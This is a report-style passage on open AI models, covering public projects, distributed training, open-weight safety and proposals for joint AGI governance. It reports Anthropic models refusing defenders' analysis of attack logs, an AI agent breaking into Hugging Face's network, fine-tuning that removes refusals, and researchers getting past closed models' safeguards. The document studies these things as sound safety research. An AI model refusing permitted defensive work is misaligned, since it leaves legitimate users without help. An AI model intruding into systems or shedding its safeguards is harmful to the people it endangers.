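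The European Union's AI Act requires developers of such models to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin scored the summary for Apertus version 1.5 in August. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gives its general information section only 48 for clarity.

### What public money adds

Public funders don't need to earn their money back from the model, so they can pay for things that companies have little reason to offer, such as work on small languages and independence from foreign suppliers. The Apertus team prepared training data for Romansh, a Swiss national language with only tens of thousands of speakers. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the canton of Ticino runs the model on its own premises to translate sensitive government documents. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses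 it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Public AI offers a version that anyone can try without an account, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*.

The Swiss project has used a lot of computing by academic standards. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at Ai2's rate of $2 per chip-hour. But Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" but about AI that organisations can trust and build on. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year, and weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive.

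Public funding has given Swiss voters little direct control over what Apertus says. The developers wrote a charter for how it should answer on controversial subjects, and they list as future work finding out what the Swiss public wants. Voters can influence the project through the politicians who fund the universities, which is more than Google's users can do.

Taxpayers fund only part of the American award, which is worth $152 million over five years. Nvidia provides $77 million of it. Nvidia sells chips used to train models, so it gains if more people can train them. The award comes to about $30 million a year, whereas Bengio and colleagues estimated that training one leading system costs hundreds of millions.

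### How secure are these projects?

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 because he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. The chair of its board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire reported that by May at least ten people had left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. They joined a group led by Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder. The Olmo 3 paper lists six of them among its 30 core contributors.

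Money was part of the reason. The Fund for Science and Technology had given Ai2 a yearly budget but was switching to funding individual proposals. People familiar with the change told GeekWire they expected it to favour practical applications over open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was the same and that it was still developing its own strategy.

Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, and the new cluster paid for by the NSF and Nvidia began operating in May. In October, Ai2 published training code for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less computing power to train and run. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with checkpoints from throughout training. Ai2 presents them as a modern successor to EleutherAI's Pythia and, in *Introducing Olmicro*,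 describes them as suited to researchers with modest computing power. Models of this size are valuable for science, but their release does not show that a non-profit can keep training large ones, which Hilf doubted.

If Ai2 did stop, anyone could carry on from Olmo 3, because the data and code are public. People who know how to use them would be harder to replace, and Microsoft has now hired several. Apertus looks steadier, since two universities and a national supercomputing centre back it and it doesn't depend on one donor. EPFL promises regular updates over the coming years, but it names no budget, and the work needs time on a machine that other scientists also want to use.

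### How DiLoCo works

All these models were trained on chips that sat close together. Training normally splits each batch of text among many chips. After every step, the chips pool their corrections to the model's parameters so that they all continue from the same version. Inside a data centre, special cables make this fast.

Over the internet it is hopelessly slow. Take a model with 10 billion parameters and corrections of 4 bytes each:

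10 billion × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes = 320 gigabits

Sending that once over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 320 seconds. If computing a step takes 40 seconds, the chips sit idle almost 90% of the time.

In November 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
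2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for many steps. An ordinary training algorithm, the inner optimiser, makes these adjustments.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the round began, and the sites average these changes.
4. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model. All sites copy the result and begin again.

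For a single parameter, the outer update looks like this:

new value = old value + outer learning rate × (average change + momentum from earlier rounds)

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.10 and 1.30, the average change is 0.20. With an outer learning rate of 0.7 and no momentum yet, the new value is 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 1.14. Momentum carries over part of the previous rounds' changes, so the parameter moves faster if the sites keep increasing it, while changes that reflect one site's unusual batch of text tend to cancel out.

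The saving comes from sharing changes less often and sending less data each time. Suppose the sites in the earlier example share their changes every 100 steps and round each one to 1 byte. They then send 10 gigabytes each time, which takes 80 seconds, or an average of 0.8 seconds a step. That is 400 times less than before, and the chips wait only about 2% of the time.

Copies of a model that train apart for long enough might drift in directions that don't average into anything useful. Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight groups of chips that shared changes only every 500 steps, and the result was as good as with constant communication. Their models had at most 400 million parameters, so the experiment gave little evidence about large ones.

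DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites but not the amount of computing. Each site also has to hold a full copy of the model and the records needed to train it, so a person with a laptop can't usefully join. The method suits both a university with a spare rack of chips and Google, which can use it to connect its many data centres.

### From INTELLECT-1 to INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, used DiLoCo for the first large test outside Google. It finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in November 2024. Every 100 steps, the sites shared their changes to the model, using 1 byte per parameter, as in the example above. Thirty contributors supplied computing power, with up to 112 H100 chips on three continents working at once. Training on 1 trillion tokens took 42 days, and the chips spent 83% of the time computing despite the slow connections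 between sites.

The model was weak. It scored 37.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, while Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from 2023 trained on twice as much data, scored 45.3%. But Prime Intellect had shown that the method worked at this scale, and it released the model, data and code.

Prime Intellect then turned to improving an existing model. INTELLECT-2, of May 2025, applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B. This suits scattered computers better, because most of the work is having the model attempt problems repeatedly, which a volunteer's machine can do alone, sending back only text. Since anybody could take part, Prime Intellect also had to check that contributors had run the model rather than made up the answers. The gain was small, with the score on one mathematics competition rising from 76.6% to 78.8%, and the model became slightly worse at following instructions.

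INTELLECT-3 followed in November 2025 and is far more capable than the earlier INTELLECT models. But Prime Intellect, the best-known name in distributed training, trained it on 512 chips in a single cluster, starting from the weights of a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. In January 2026 Prime Intellect also supplied 2,048 chips, again in one cluster, for Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters from the American start-up Arcee AI.

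Other groups continued to train models from scratch over the internet. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers let anyone with enough chips join the training without approval, and paid contributors through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. They called it the largest training run of its kind. The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released almost three years earlier.

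People who lend chips to such a project help build the model, but they don't necessarily get a say in it. In the INTELLECT runs, the company chose the design, the data and the aims. Open release makes the finished model available to everyone, including contributors.

### A thousandfold gap in computing

The formula from the Chinchilla discussion, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a rough comparison of these runs. The DeepSeek-V3 calculation includes only the 37 billion parameters that this mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. The Apertus figure comes from its developers. xAI has not published a figure for Grok 4, so the last row is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

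| Model | Where it trained | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Over the internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | about 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 1,000 times as much |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | One cluster | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 470 times as much |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | One cluster | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 150 times as much |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | One supercomputer | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 75 times as much |
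| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's data centre | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 probably used more, so the real gaps are likely wider.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing power used in training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, scattered projects would gain on frontier models by a factor of 4 each year and close a thousandfold gap in about five years. That seems optimistic, because fast growth is easy from a tiny start, and another thousandfold increase would take many more large contributors, who could often earn more by renting out their chips. Because scattered runs are still small, regulators who track AI through its big data centres are not yet missing much, though they would be if the trend held.

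Computing power explains only part of the difference in quality. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about half as much of it as Apertus, yet is a much stronger model. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and very experienced engineers, and it did not commit to Apertus's rules on consent or its 1,811 languages. Extra money for chips would therefore not be enough for a public project to match a good company.

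Open-weight models trail closed ones by less time than one might expect from the figures for computing. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at around three months, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts it at six to twelve months. The estimate depends on the tests used, since a model can catch up on exam questions while still lagging on long tasks. Fully open models are further behind, and the open models closest to the frontier all come from companies.

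### Open weights from companies

Many of those companies are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had just overtaken American ones in downloads of open models, with about 17% of the total in the year to August 2025.

These releases have done a lot to widen use. DeepSeek's licence lets anybody run its models and charge for the service. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so at 1 byte each it needs nine 80-gigabyte chips, which few households or small firms own. But dozens of hosting companies can offer the model, so customers who dislike one host's prices or privacy rules can switch to another, while users of a closed model have much less choice.

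They have also let more people develop models, but only from the point where the company stops. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 were built on weights that Alibaba and Z.ai gave away. Outsiders could not have rebuilt either starting model, because they had neither the data nor the full training code. Some companies hold back more. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba did not release the base model behind Qwen 3 32B, the version from before it learned to follow instructions and reason. A laboratory that wants to teach those skills in its own way has to start from a different model.

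The companies still decide which languages and safeguards future models will have, and whether to release them openly. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen3 model closed in September 2025. Meta, which had done more than any other American company to make open weights popular, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. People who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but they had no say in the change and lacked the data to train a successor.

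Chinese law also gives the government influence, because it requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or gave the official line. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer them and published the new weights. An outside developer could therefore undo a political decision in a model it had downloaded, but it had to find the problem first and would have to repeat the work for every new model DeepSeek released.

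## Can openly released models be made safe? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

Perplexity removed the political censorship from DeepSeek's R1 by fine-tuning its weights. The same technique can remove a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This mattered little while open models were weak, but by 2026 some had become very good at hacking, and the argument over releasing them had grown more urgent.

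### Who wants to restrict release, and who doesn't

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August 2026 about open-weight models with hacking capabilities near the state of the art. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, and it had signed a letter supporting open weights a month earlier.

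Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* had already raised a worry much like the one Ilya Sutskever raised in 2016. In Bergal's version, a very large number of people are able to build an unsafe AGI before anyone builds a safe one.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is more concerned about power. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* warns that without strong open models, expertise could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern AI. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable ones are Chinese. American developers could not remove the danger just by stopping their own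 releases.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts open release of advanced models but asks developers to build in safeguards that still work after someone has modified the model. Whether such safeguards are possible is partly a technical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

### A defender turns to an open model

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack came from a combination of OpenAI's models, including one not yet released.

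Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept the attack data in-house, according to The Stack. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", Fortune (2026) reported.

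Sacks was right about this case, which also showed that a model can do damage while its developer keeps the weights private. But hackers could download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face could, and defenders don't necessarily need public weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, so a company that registers in advance could have one ready when an attack starts.

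### Marginal risk in six steps

If 5 in every 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with the tools they already have, and 6 would succeed with a new model, the model's marginal risk (the risk it adds) is 1 in 1,000.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating it in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Applied to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and to biological weapons, the steps look like this:

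1. **Identify the threat.** A person with little training wants to make a known pathogen and needs help when the laboratory work goes wrong.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** That person can already use textbooks, search engines and other downloadable models, such as DeepSeek's R1.
3. **Consider existing defences.** Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and the person still needs a laboratory.
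4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Testers compare gpt-oss with the alternatives, after removing its safeguards as an attacker would.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Better DNA screening would help, but a vaccine would be slow to arrive.
6. **State the uncertainties.** A model that answers questions about experiments well may be less useful to someone actually doing them.

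Most developers of open models have done too little on the fourth step. They have usually tested only the version they planned to release.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking.

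The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

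The hacking version improved little and stayed below o3. In simulated networks, all the models failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints. They mostly lacked general skills, such as managing time and using tools properly, rather than knowledge of hacking.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either area. Another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company went ahead with the release.

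The comparison with other open models probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because the researchers trained only gpt-oss to be dangerous, and the other models would probably have become more dangerous with the same training. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because the same ability is more dangerous in a model that OpenAI can't monitor or repair.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can also add up. If ten releases each add 1 success per 1,000 attackers to the original 5, the total triples to 15, although no single release looked serious. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

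*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case testing of open-weight models as still uncommon. Thinking Machines, however, fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before releasing the weights. It found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did.

### Deep Ignorance: removing knowledge before training

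OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training text, cutting several collections by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology as a similar one trained without the cut. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a more thorough approach, based on an idea of Stella Biderman's. They reasoned that if a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has much less to uncover.

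O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.
2. A small language model, which the researchers trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to contain dangerous knowledge.

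The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. For most of the training of their main filtered models, the researchers took a stricter approach and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the total. This could remove harmless pages, such as one about hospital hygiene, along with pages about altering viruses. One model used the second stage late in training, which let in more harmless science.

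They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the design of EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

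The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

#### Resistance to fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply to models that are already trained. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore less likely to restore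 that knowledge by accident.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive open release, but the safeguard doesn't make a model tamper-proof. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, so a determined attacker could easily train for longer. Good training material would be harder to get. The datasets and tests the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But only one skilled group would have to spend that much, because it could post the altered model for everyone else.

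#### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested the models with and without a summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with it. None of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

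O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This makes the weakness less serious, though a model might still help a novice understand a paper or combine information from several.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour, because a model needs particular documents to learn how a virus spreads but can be abusive without any precise facts. Hacking may be a difficult case too, because finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skills as finding one to exploit it. A stronger model might also work out some of the missing biology for itself, which Thinking Machines considers an open question. The study could not settle it because the models tested were small and weak for their size.

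EleutherAI and AISI released the models and the code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Publishing those documents would have given attackers a ready-made collection.

### How quickly open models catch up

Filtering won't protect people from models whose developers don't use it, so defenders also need to know how soon the abilities of today's best closed models will be available to everyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the research group Epoch AI's own index. The most recent result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

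| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | About 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6–7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Hacking | About 5 |

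The estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is still shrinking. But even a steady gap means open models keep getting more dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. By November anyone could download Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor in three of AISI's simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

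Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The open models' safeguards did little to slow testers. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The non-profit FAR.AI also found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can still fix those safeguards.

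### Safety research that needed open weights

Much of what researchers know about weak safeguards comes from open models. They examined the weights of these models and found that training a model to refuse often changes little more than the first few words of its answers. Developers of closed models can use such findings to test their own safeguards, but attackers can read the findings too.

Google DeepMind released one of the largest sets of tools for such work, Gemma Scope, in July 2024. While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers that people can't read. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 small networks, called sparse autoencoders, for the Gemma 2 models. Each one rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a catalogue of thousands, many of which correspond to something recognisable. For the word "bank" in a sentence about loans, the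 active features might include one for finance and one for buildings. A researcher can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answer changes.

Outsiders could not do this with the closed Gemini models. Training the autoencoders also took far more computing power than most universities had, so Google's release gave outside researchers more than the Gemma weights alone would have. In December 2025 the company released a second version of the autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

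So far, the tools have been more useful for exploring models than for protecting people. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simpler method was better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, and the team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Outsiders could check the result on the same open models.

Some of this research could happen without public release. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted researchers access to a model's internals before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. That would avoid much of the risk, but the developer would choose who gets access and could exclude critics.

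### What developers publish about safety

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules, such as Google's Frontier Safety Framework, that list dangerous abilities and the protections they require. The non-profit projects have published far fewer such rules. EleutherAI said in 2021 that some models would be too large to release but did not set a size limit. BLOOM's licence and Apertus's usage policy set rules for users but no conditions under which the developers would withhold a model. Such conditions matter less for models well behind the frontier. These projects also publish their training data or the means to rebuild it, so outsiders can check what went into a model instead of trusting a policy.

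The lack of rules is a bigger problem for companies whose open-weight models are close to the frontier. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It was more careful with GLM-5.3. In August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. Two weeks is enough to find some serious problems, but many hospitals and small firms would need longer to fix their software.

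In November Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk stays acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer limits access, for example to vetted researchers, or releases the model in stages.
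- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Z.ai and Concordia AI want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and to set lower danger thresholds than for a closed model. This is sensible, and stricter than testing only the released version. But their framework is advice for developers in general, not a promise by Z.ai. It also leaves out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That may be true of present models, but it doesn't address Bergal's concern, which was about AGI.

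Thinking Machines promises to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. It had four outside organisations test Inkling, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. But the company has not yet said what evidence would stop a release, and its safety post gives conclusions without scores. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

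### Who can act after a harmful release

If researchers discover a month after a model's release that a modified copy gives real help with making a toxin, the developer can't recall the copies people already have. Hosting sites can delete theirs, but people often upload modified versions without the original restrictions, which makes them harder to track. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model or report suspicious customers. This could stop many people from using the largest models, which need a lot of hardware. Inkling, for example, has 975 billion parameters and would fill at least thirteen 80-gigabyte chips at one byte per parameter.

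Governments can still prosecute people who misuse a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can also work after developers lose control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. It is less clear who is responsible for the harm that misuse causes. European Union guidance treats someone who changes a general-purpose model significantly enough as its legal "provider", but a criminal who does so is unlikely to meet a provider's legal obligations.

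Governments have more influence before a model's weights are public. Britain and the United States published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*), about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Neither government could make the Chinese company wait. The White House had set up voluntary reviews of some closed frontier models, but these reportedly did not cover open ones.

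## 2023 to 2026: proposals for joint AGI development and shared oversight

A government can rarely make a foreign developer delay a dangerous model, and a laboratory that delays alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and the heads of the laboratories have proposed two remedies. In the first, governments would build AGI together so that no one would be racing to build it first. In the second, developers would still compete, but a shared body could test their models and slow all of them down at once.

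### The "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" often have little in common besides the name. In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned governments to fund a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 chips and to release its models as open source. That October, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a highly secure laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) proposed a national AGI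 agency in the United States and a coalition of democracies to share research, with a special tax on technology companies as one source of funding. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its plan for shared AI computing centres to CERN, but these centres would rent computing power to many users rather than build a single AGI.

Demis Hassabis has supported versions of the idea too. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that he would like to see a CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day an agency to audit AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency audits nuclear sites. A paper that July by Google DeepMind researchers, Yoshua Bengio and others had described a safety project of this kind, which would give researchers large computers and access to companies' models. The project might, however, draw safety experts away from the companies that most needed them.

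| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would own the results | Who would decide on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Governments | Anyone could use them | Nobody, since everything would be open |
| MAGIC | Member states | The consortium | The consortium |
| Leader | Governments, perhaps through a tax on technology companies | Not settled | Not settled |
| Forethought | Member states and investors | The project | Mainly the founding states |

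CERN can publish everything because findings such as the discovery of the Higgs boson don't give readers power over other people. An AGI's weights might give that power to someone who downloads them, so a joint AGI project has to choose between CERN's openness and tight security. The more dangerous its founders expect AGI to be, the less open the project can be.

### One project, one monopoly

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a single project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. (Forethought is a research group, and it calls the note work in progress.) Its case depends on the alternative:

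- Compared with private companies under regulation, a joint project could hold a monopoly on AGI, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. Governments might also protect the weights better. But the project would put more power in one place and might innovate less.
- Compared with a project run by the US government alone, it would make it harder for one country's leaders to use AGI to set up a dictatorship. It would probably be slower and more bureaucratic, and more participants would mean more places to steal from.
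- A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy, but Forethought considers it less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council.

The monopoly creates both the main benefit and the main danger. With no close rivals, the leading team in Nick Bostrom's example could spend six extra months on safety work. But competition also protects people. An engineer who objects to Google's military contracts can now leave for another laboratory, and a customer can switch to another model. Neither would have that option if only one project were allowed to build AGI.

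Forethought proposed a design called "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that built a satellite network in the 1960s. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Google DeepMind, to develop the models, but would own them itself. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies.

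Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make routine decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders. The draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement.

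Forethought also proposes physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. These checks would make a takeover harder, but a government that controls a data centre can send engineers to remove its kill switch.

The plan does more than most to share profits. It would divide half of the 10% equally among qualifying countries and the other half according to population. If every country qualified, Kenya would get about 0.06% of the shares. If the project were worth $10 trillion, that would be about $6 billion, or a little over $100 for each Kenyan.

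Members would also agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. That limit is only about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Grok 4, so companies would have to give up their core work. Forethought thinks the United States might accept in order to share costs, attract foreign talent and secure its chip supply, and because allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines. It admits that many such threats look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

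### LawZero's Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio started a much smaller project without waiting for governments. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, aims to build AI that is safe by design. It began with about $30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the early DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn.

Most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. In a February 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions. Both would estimate their own uncertainty, so that the system would not rely entirely on the theory it rated most likely.

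One use would be to check other companies' agents. Suppose an agent wants to run a command on a hospital's server, and Scientist AI has two theories about it:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of serious harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The command installs a routine update | 90% | 0.1% |
| The command deletes patient records | 10% | 60% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.061, or about 6%. If the hospital's limit is 1%, the system blocks the command. A system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed it.

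This approach addresses overconfidence well, but it needs a system that generates the right theories and weighs them well, which takes a lot of computing when there are millions of theories instead of two. A person could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. A system that only answers questions can't replace the agents companies sell, so LawZero's best chance of influence may be as a supplier of safeguards.

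The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not test a finished system. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that work since then had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. LawZero's starting budget would pay for about eleven training runs like the larger Olmo 3 model's, but only a small fraction of the cost of one leading system. Its donors and board control it privately, as at most non-profits.

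### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, giving the largest companies a place to cooperate. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, but the Forum's membership is still much narrower than the Partnership on AI's. The Forum publishes advice on testing and safety policies, and it worked with several philanthropists to set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

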